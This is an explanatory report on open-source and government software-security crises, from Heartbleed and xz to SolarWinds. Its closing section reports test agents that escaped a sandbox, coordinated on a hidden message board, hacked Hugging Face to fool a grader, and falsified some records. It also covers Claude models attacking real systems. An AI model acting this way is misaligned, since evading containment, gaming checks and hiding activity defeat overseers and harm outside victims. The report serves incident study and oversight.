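Press reports focused on the roughly $2,000 a year that OpenSSL received in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. The figure is a little unfair because it leaves out the fees that the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, earned from contract work, though these never exceeded $1 million in a year. Steve Marquess, who handled the foundation's finances, explained in April 2014 that nearly all these contracts paid for something a particular customer wanted, and hardly any paid for reviewing old code.

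The project was short of developers as well as money. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody qualified had time to carry out. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time developers. In the week after the flaw became news, about 200 people donated some $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Marquess was grateful, but thought the money should come from governments and from the large companies that sold products containing OpenSSL and had "never lifted a finger to contribute".

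### What the Core Infrastructure Initiative bought

Some of those companies responded quickly. On 24 April, seventeen days after the patch, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected software. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the backers. Ars Technica reported that thirteen companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. Five more joined in May, and by the following year commitments had reached about $5.5 million, according to eWeek (2015). For most of these companies, $100,000 was probably less than the yearly cost of one experienced engineer.

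The Initiative paid Henson and another maintainer, Andy Polyakov, to work on OpenSSL full time. It also paid for the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. Donations supported two more developers.

Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, measured the effect of the crisis by fitting one trend line to the monthly figures before it and another to those after it, then taking the gap between the lines. Code changes jumped from about 46 a month to about 168. The team began requiring a second person to review each change, and automated tests increased from 42 to 152 over several versions.

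People reported 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, compared with 64 in the previous sixteen years. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The increase was good news because it meant that people were finally looking for vulnerabilities, whereas Microsoft had offered falling bulletin counts as evidence of safer software.

Most of the improvements were still in place at the end of 2019. Walden had no similar project to compare with OpenSSL, so he could not separate the effect of the money from that of sudden fame, which also brought in hundreds of new contributors. Most contributed only once, and someone had to review their work, so the full-time developers probably made the larger difference. A security audit that the Initiative paid for seems to have mattered less, since only one of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports credits the auditors.

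The Initiative did less for other projects. It supported the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks in agreement, and also a hostile group that had broken away from it. This left two underfunded projects instead of one, and the Initiative renewed neither grant for 2017, according to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*. The Initiative's survey had identified more than 170 projects that might be at risk. In June 2015, the Linux Foundation (2015) announced that the Initiative was giving nearly $500,000 to three projects. At the same average grant, helping 170 projects would have cost about $28 million, five times what the backers had promised.

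### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

In August 2020 the Linux Foundation combined its security efforts in a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (OpenSSF, 2025). It was sixteen months old when the next crisis, Log4Shell, began.

Many programs written in Java use a component called Log4j to log what happens while they run. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted an outside contributor's feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to look something up on another computer. An attacker could type such an instruction into any field the program logged, such as the user name on a login page. Log4j would then download a program from the attacker's computer and run it.

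The fullest account of the Log4Shell flaw is *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had created by executive order. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The maintainers added a fix to their public code on 5 December. A Chinese security firm published details of the flaw on the 9th, a day before the maintainers released the finished update. The board suspected, but could not confirm, that someone had worked out the flaw from the fix.

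Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so every organisation had to search its own systems. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about a year's work for sixteen people. By comparison, the Core Infrastructure Initiative had paid for two people at OpenSSL. Users of free software clearly do spend resources on its flaws, but they do so separately and only after the flaws are discovered.

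The government could force some of those users to act. It ordered civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks, and the FTC warned companies that it would pursue any that left consumers' data exposed. The board heard that this warning had prompted a lot of patching. The board found less damage than experts had feared, though few victims were required to report attacks.

The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for "perhaps a decade or longer". That forecast looks sound so far. An OpenSSF official told Cybersecurity Dive that the flawed version still made up 13 percent of Log4j downloads in 2025. A free, safe version had been available for more than three years, so paying the maintainers more would not have protected these users.

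The White House called technology companies to a meeting on 13 January 2022. The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF organised a second meeting in May, where they presented a ten-part plan costing about $150 million over two years. The plan included yearly reviews of up to 200 critical components and a team of experts to help maintainers in emergencies. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the Linux Foundation (2022).

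Much less than that was available in the first year. OpenSSF's general manager, Brian Behlendorf, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the $30 million had been in pledges, not cash, and that the $150 million represented what was possible. OpenSSF's main grant programme, Alpha-Omega, raised $7.5 million in 2022 and gave out about $2 million to strengthen security teams at large open-source foundations. Behlendorf did not give a total for the whole plan. He had hoped that insurers, which were starting to cover losses from cyberattacks, would also contribute, but that was taking time.

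Part of the pledge was services and staff time, which a company can easily redirect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the second meeting. Aeva Black, who later led open-source security work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive that several companies then moved developers from open-source security to AI, and that the pledges had "not materialized at the amount promised". Microsoft did not dispute Black's account of the staff moves but said it was still deeply involved. Amazon said it was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell. Black also said the Trump administration had not followed through on $11 million the Biden administration had promised in 2024. Cuts and departures nearly ended CISA's open-source security work, though the agency says it remains committed to it.

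The effort still produced useful tools. OpenSSF's Sigstore lets developers sign their code so that others can detect tampering, and the repositories from which programmers download packages became more secure. Like Certificate Transparency, these measures rely on a few central services rather than on every project doing the work itself.

### The xz backdoor

In October 2021, a month before an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to xz, a file-compression component used in Linux. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack that followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

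Jia Tan kept sending useful work. Other correspondents, who were probably invented, complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports from a free Google service that tests open-source code for flaws.

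In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in xz's test files and published a version with an extra script that built the code into the finished component. On several kinds of Linux, the remote login program loads part of xz, so the attacker could have run any command on those machines without logging in. A developer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor and warned the makers of Linux systems on 28 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their regular releases.

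The attack suggests that money could help but is not a complete remedy. A paid colleague might have spared Collin the exhaustion that the attackers exploited. But paying contributors does not verify their identities. For more than two years Jia Tan looked like the kind of hard-working volunteer a funder would want to support, and might well have received the money. To guard against such an attack, funding would have had to pay for an independent person to check each release, including the test files and scripts that few people read.

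### Why the money faded, and what Europe did instead

Suppose 1,000 companies use a component, and a flaw in it would cost each of them $10,000. Spending $2 million on maintenance would prevent the flaw and save them $10 million in total. But a company that paid for it alone would spend $2 million to save $10,000. If the others all paid their $2,000 share, a company could pay nothing and still get the same safe component, so in both cases it does better by not paying.

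The largest companies have enough at stake to pay anyway, which helps explain why Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate every time. But they can stop whenever something else seems more urgent. They can also protect themselves independently, as Google did after Heartbleed by making its own version of OpenSSL. Visa could stop a shop from taking cards, and Chrome could refuse a certificate, but an open-source licence lets a company use the code whether or not it contributes. The White House could only invite companies to a meeting. The repositories come closest to having such power, but their rules bind the maintainers who upload code, not the companies that download it.

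Five years after Log4Shell, no company faces a penalty for failing to contribute, so the funding campaigns were not a durable response. OpenSSL's stricter practices lasted longer, but they apply only to that project.

New money has continued to arrive in modest amounts. By February 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many projects keep their code, had given $1.38 million to 138 projects (GitHub, *Securing the AI software supply chain*, 2026). That is $10,000 each, enough for one week's work at the rate Marquess charged in 2014. The Open Source Endowment, founded by the investor Konstantin Vinogradov, is trying to avoid repeated appeals for money by investing donations and spending only the returns (FOSS Force, 2026).

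Linux Foundation (2026) announced that seven donors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026. This time AI prompted the donations, which Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* presents as help for maintainers against AI-driven threats. Maintainers also need help with the volume of AI-written reports and patches. Black described the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, as "underwater" from sorting through worthless ones. Maintainers also have to fix the real flaws found with AI, such as those behind the PHP2Shell emergency of October 2026.

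The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead places legal duties on companies that sell software and connected devices. Behlendorf objected in 2023 that the draft would burden people just for publishing open-source code. The version adopted in October 2024 largely exempts non-commercial projects and sets lighter duties, without fines, for foundations that support them. A manufacturer must check the components it uses, including free ones, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

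The Act makes manufacturers responsible for the whole product, so relying on a neglected component becomes a risk to them as well as to their customers. It does not require anyone to pay a maintainer, and a manufacturer could comply by repairing only its own copy of the component and passing on the fix. The adopted text set 11 September 2026 as the date from which manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already using, and 11 December 2027 for most of the other duties.

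## SolarWinds, the Microsoft cloud breach and US government software rules

The European Union imposed duties on software makers through legislation. The United States had tried something similar three years earlier by presidential order, after Russian spies hid code in a routine software update and used it to enter federal networks. An order can take effect without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. By January 2026 the Trump administration had dismissed the outside members of the order's investigative board and dropped its main demand on software suppliers.

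### A tampered update

Many federal agencies used Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring and managing devices on large networks. According to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, intruders entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

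The intruders added their code to Orion while SolarWinds was building new versions, so the company digitally signed the tampered update and delivered it to customers during 2020. Slammer and Blaster had hit people who put off installing updates, but this attack endangered those who installed them promptly. Checking the signature would not have helped them, because the file came from SolarWinds.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The intruders spied on far fewer. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one recipient in 165. The security firm FireEye found the intrusion in November 2020, after discovering a breach of its own systems, and the news became public in December.

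Intrusions that go undetected for a long time usually do little to focus policymakers' attention, but the victims in these cases included the policymakers' own departments, so nobody had to persuade policymakers that the problem was real.

### What the executive order asked of suppliers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, relying on the government's purchasing power. Few companies write a separate version of their software for federal agencies, so conditions on government sales should also improve the software everyone else buys.

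The main condition was a signed statement from the supplier. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to use software only from suppliers who declared that they followed secure-development practices set out by NIST, the government's standards institute. Among other things, suppliers had to declare that they built their software in a protected environment separate from the rest of their network, a requirement aimed at what had gone wrong at SolarWinds.

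Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. Such lists would have spared agencies much of the search for affected software when Log4Shell became public seven months after the order. But they would not have exposed the SolarWinds tampering, because the intruders hid their code inside a legitimate component.

The order's third idea was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which later wrote the fullest account of Log4Shell. Officials and private experts would investigate major incidents together, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. The resemblance was partly superficial. The NTSB has a statutory basis, members with fixed terms, and the power to compel testimony, whereas the cyber board existed under the order, the Secretary of Homeland Security chose its members, and companies could decline to answer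 its questions. The order required the board to start with SolarWinds, but it began with Log4j and never published a review of SolarWinds.

### A forged login to Microsoft's cloud

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), explains how intruders stole e-mail in May and June 2023. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators linked to China, got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

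After someone logs in to a cloud e-mail service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small file that names the user and carries the provider's digital signature. The mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key used to create these signatures can therefore forge a token that the server will accept for any user the key covers, without knowing that user's password.

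Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Two safeguards should have made it useless against the State Department. First, Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys by hand after a large cloud outage, and it had not finished an automatic system to take over. Second, a consumer key should not have opened business and government mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it do so, which gave the intruders access to almost any account on the service.

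The State Department detected the breach before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw odd activity in the mail system, and the next day an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off. The alert relied on a log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft supplied that log only to premium customers, so an agency on a cheaper plan could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft then took ten days to realise that the intruders were using forged tokens. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how they had obtained the signing key, including the use of a quantum computer, but had confirmed none of them when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later.

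### The board's verdict and the Gates memo

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", mostly by reasoning about what Microsoft could have done differently. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished the automatic system, or set up an alert for old keys. Even after the key was stolen, the State Department would have been safe if Microsoft had kept consumer and business accounts properly apart.

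Any chain of errors looks avoidable in hindsight, so the comparison with Microsoft's competitors is stronger evidence that the breach could have been prevented. Google recorded many of the tokens it issued in a database, so a forged token with a valid signature could still fail because it matched no record. Amazon's system signed each request separately, so a stolen signature could authorise only that one action. The board found that each technical practice it recommended was already used by at least one large provider. The industry linked Storm-0558 to the 2009 attacks on Google and more than two dozen other companies. After those attacks, the board found, Microsoft's major competitors had all redesigned their systems against this kind of theft.

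The board was equally critical of what Microsoft told its customers. On 6 September 2023 the company said publicly that the intruders had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence the file had contained the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, reasonably, since customers who believe Microsoft knows how the key was stolen will assume it has fixed the flaw.

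In January 2024, while the review was still under way, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. The SVR, the service behind the SolarWinds attack, had read sensitive corporate e-mail, and Microsoft later added that it had also reached some of the company's source code. The board cited this as further evidence that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

To make the point, it quoted at length from Bill Gates's 2002 memo telling staff to put security before features, and wrote that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". (It described Gates as chief executive at the time, but Steve Ballmer had held that post since 2000.) The quoted passage included Gates's praise for recent security changes to Outlook, whose web version Storm-0558 later used to read its victims' mail.

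The board also asked Microsoft's leaders to consider slowing work on new cloud features until security had improved substantially, which would have been a milder version of the 2002 halt in Windows development. The case shows that a compulsory process can last twenty years while the main risks shift to areas it doesn't cover. The Security Development Lifecycle was still in use and governed how programmers wrote code, but the failures of 2023 were mostly in how Microsoft managed keys and accounts.

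### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, three months after the government said the board would investigate. In May 2024, a month after the report came out, the company expanded the initiative and said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to meeting security milestones. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*.

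Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Its *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the claim to be the largest because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products, as it did in 2002. Measured by labour, Microsoft is probably right. Even if all 8,500 people trained in 2002 did nothing else for two months, their work would total about 1,400 person-years, against some 31,000 for the newer programme. Thurrott's objection still has force because outsiders could see that work on Windows had stopped in 2002, whereas they must rely on Microsoft's account of what its engineers did in the newer programme.

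Rob Joyce, who served on the board, was more favourable. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), published just after the report, he wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated systems and improve basic security.

Microsoft's fourth progress report on the initiative, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives in April 2025. If that number has not changed, ten objectives fall into none of these groups.

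The individual figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) look better. Logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password, now protect 99.97 percent of user-device pairs inside the company. These logins would not have stopped Storm-0558, which needed no passwords. A more relevant figure is the 98.7 percent reported for "cross-boundary credential isolation", which seems to mean that a key or login stolen in one part of Microsoft's systems will not work in another. The company also removed 1.4 million unused applications. It left executive pay out of both its web summaries of the report.

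Microsoft chose these measures and reported its own results. The board had foreseen this problem and recommended that CISA check with the major cloud providers each year which safeguards they used, then publish their answers and the names of any that refused to reply. CISA has since lost about 1,000 workers, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The government also could not credibly threaten to stop buying from Microsoft, because it uses the company's products almost everywhere, much the same difficulty Visa had faced with Heartland.

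### What the next administration withdrew

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump began his second term, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*). The cyber board lost all its members from outside government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks, at the time.

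In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), one computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's other committees called the dismissals dangerous and purely political, and predicted that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. Saving money is unlikely to have been the main reason, since the memo treated every committee alike, regardless of what it cost or produced. In March the department announced that it would abolish several committees. The Tracking Project does not list the cyber board among them, so the board seems to still exist legally but have no members.

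The government dropped the requirement for supplier statements in two steps. Four days before leaving office, Biden had signed Executive Order 14144, which would have written the statements into federal contracts and required suppliers to send evidence for CISA to check. Trump deleted those passages by executive order on 6 June 2025 (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). His order did not change the OMB memos behind the original 2022 rule, so that rule remained. *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the order as removing the requirement for suppliers to make statements at all, but this was true only of Biden's stricter version.

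OMB cancelled these rules on 23 January 2026. The new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. An agency may still ask for the old form or a list of components, but it does not have to.

Between those two steps, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, permanently dropped what remained of its case against SolarWinds on 20 November 2025. It had sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, leaving those about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), gives no reason for the decision beyond "the exercise of its discretion",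 and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

This was less clearly a political reversal than the other two, because the court had already rejected most of the case and many security professionals disliked it. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, they feared that security chiefs would stop writing down frank internal warnings if prosecutors could use them against the company. The same worry came up when readers urged Mozilla to expel Comodo along with DigiNotar. It applies less to the remaining claims, which concerned what SolarWinds had told the public. But those claims are hard to separate from internal warnings, since the easiest way to prove a public statement false is to find an internal document that contradicts it.

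### Whether the statements were paperwork

OMB director Russell Vought wrote in the January memo that the rules were "unproven and burdensome" and rewarded compliance over real investment in security. He also objected that they did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks.

SolarWinds offers some support for this view, because it had a reassuring security statement on its website while the SVR was inside its network. A signed government form would have carried more legal risk than a web page, but the form relied on the supplier's own judgment, and a careless company may sincerely believe it is careful. Even outside assessors can miss problems, as the card industry's did when they passed Heartland.

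The argument that the rules worked relies largely on how many required tasks officials completed. GAO found that, by March 2024, agencies had fully carried out 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight requirements in the 2021 order, including 16 of the 17 on the software supply chain. In a report from the Commerce Department and NIST, Raimondo wrote of "significant progress" on that part of the order. But completing these tasks does not show that government suppliers became harder to break into, and Storm-0558 opened Raimondo's own mailbox, among others.

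A better argument for the statements is that before an executive signs a declaration to the government, someone in the company has to find out whether it is true, and that check alone may reveal an unprotected build server. A common form also takes less work than its critics suggest. A supplier with twenty agencies as customers could fill in one form for all of them, whereas under the new policy it may face twenty different sets of questions. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a single approach for every agency.

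It is fair to call the rules "unproven", but mostly because they had so little time to work. CISA published the final form only in March 2024, so agencies collected it for less than two years. Vought's memo contains no estimate of what the rules cost and no evidence that they failed. Nobody checked the completed forms, and the obvious fix was to start checking them. Biden's last order would have done that, but the administration deleted the provision seven months before it condemned the rules as an exercise in compliance.

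Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry had read the earlier deletion as a sign that the administration disliked the form. If so, suppliers had good reason to stop spending money on the form well before the rule ended.

### What survived

Trump edited the earlier cybersecurity orders rather than revoking them, so much of their content is still in place. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. The June 2025 order told NIST to update its secure-development framework and write guidance on installing patches safely. It also kept a plan for security labels on connected consumer devices, which began as a pilot scheme in the 2021 order. Under the plan, such devices sold to the government should carry the label from 4 January 2027.

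Most of the surviving measures either bind the government itself or merely advise companies. The tasks that agencies had finished needed no further enforcement, and suppliers can ignore NIST's framework without penalty. The administration removed the part that required officials to keep making demands of reluctant companies. It needed only an OMB memo to do this, whereas a state must go through its legislature to repeal a breach-notification law. The supplier rule lasted until about six weeks after the fifth anniversary of the SolarWinds disclosure, but it was not a durable response, since suppliers now face no general penalty for refusing to sign.

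The lists of components have better prospects in Europe, where the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw one up for each product. Many companies that sell to US agencies also sell there. Microsoft's initiative has also continued, largely regardless of who is president. It is a response to the embarrassment of both the company and its customers, and as in 2002, its survival depends on the company's leaders.

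The board is the clearest loss, because nothing has replaced it. It worked for about three years, although Downs expected institutions created in a crisis to persist. Its Salt Typhoon investigation had no public result. In September 2026, nearly two years after that intrusion came to light, two senators proposed a group of officials and companies to write voluntary standards for telephone networks (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

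Congress is also considering a replacement with a firmer legal basis, prompted this time by AI agents that broke into outside computer systems. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a board of five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would investigate near misses as well as successful attacks, but would not assign legal blame (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

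Markey's design closely follows the NTSB's and would correct the 2021 cyber board's two main weaknesses, its dependence on the goodwill of companies and of the president. A statute would not protect the new board completely, since Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman in May 2025 before his term ended, though the agency kept investigating crashes. But abolishing a statutory board would take an act of Congress, while the cyber board had no statute and its members were dismissed by a departmental memo. The White House's 2026 accord with AI companies has no statute behind it either.

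## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, but they got out. No person had ordered the break-in, and the bills for a new review board followed it. By late September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute had all acknowledged that agents under test had targeted real organisations too.

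The companies changed a good deal of their own practice in response. Governments have so far mostly asked questions and collected promises.

### Who found out, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards used in its public products because it wanted to see the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

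On 8 July agents reached the internet through a service that supplied their software packages, and used the same service to leave one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

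Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring, and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff could tell that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from end to end, but not which model it used or who was behind it. They had more than 17,000 recorded events to review, and the commercial AI models they first tried refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

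OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets. Staff connected the two cases on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July. Going public within a day of making the connection was quick compared with DigiNotar, which kept quiet for six weeks after finding its break-in, although OpenAI had seen parts of what happened long before.

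### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' behaviour at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
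| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The June warning is the most troubling of the three because the responders let the run continue even though the alarm worked and they correctly understood what was happening. The July repair accidentally wiped the message board, but agents built another within about a day of the tests restarting.

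OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) argues that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, and a monitor tuned on an attack will be good at detecting that attack. The alert also would not have helped if the person receiving it had made the same decision as in June.

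### What the agents wanted

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for an outside review. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These findings were odder than early accounts, which described agents stealing the answers to a test.

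Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI considers the search for solutions a more important motive than the reviewers do, but agrees that most agents already had the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating in this way, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and scored just as well.

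Impossible tasks seem to have triggered much of this. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those probably have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so relative to their numbers, they came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

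Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to reach the goal. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and took that message as permission. Some refused outright, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

METR's review was more independent than the audits that card companies and certificate authorities buy, since METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, which are what a regulator would most want to know about. METR also admitted that some of its drafting choices reflected a worry that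 a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly depended on companies' goodwill.

The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and being too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

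The two reports also seem to conflict about falsified records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had seen to falsify an agent's actions had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but METR found small, experimental falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The two findings may concern different records. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's main remedy is to have monitors read what agents write and do. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its staff gave the agents.

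### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym at once and, by 25 July, had halted all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, but has since released it. The pause resembles Microsoft's halt to Windows development in 2002, though OpenAI did not say how much its own pause cost.

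The longer-term changes concern monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, in text called a chain of thought. OpenAI already used other models to read this text in much of its training and in its staff's coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test.

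OpenAI also now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is probably the most useful change because it addresses the June mistake. Responders knew then that the alarm was genuine, so the new rule would have required them to stop the run if the alert had counted as severe enough. OpenAI is working on a system that would shut down a test automatically if nobody responds.

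Other measures put high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation and train models to report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

### Other companies check their records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the Hugging Face intrusion, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

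Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor running the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. In one test, the made-up target's name matched a real company's web address, and four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company. All four eventually recognised that the system was real, but none stopped for that reason.

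A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, which would make its plan "NOT okay", but decided that it wasn't, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. A third, experimental model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic found the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but warned that three incidents cannot establish a trend.

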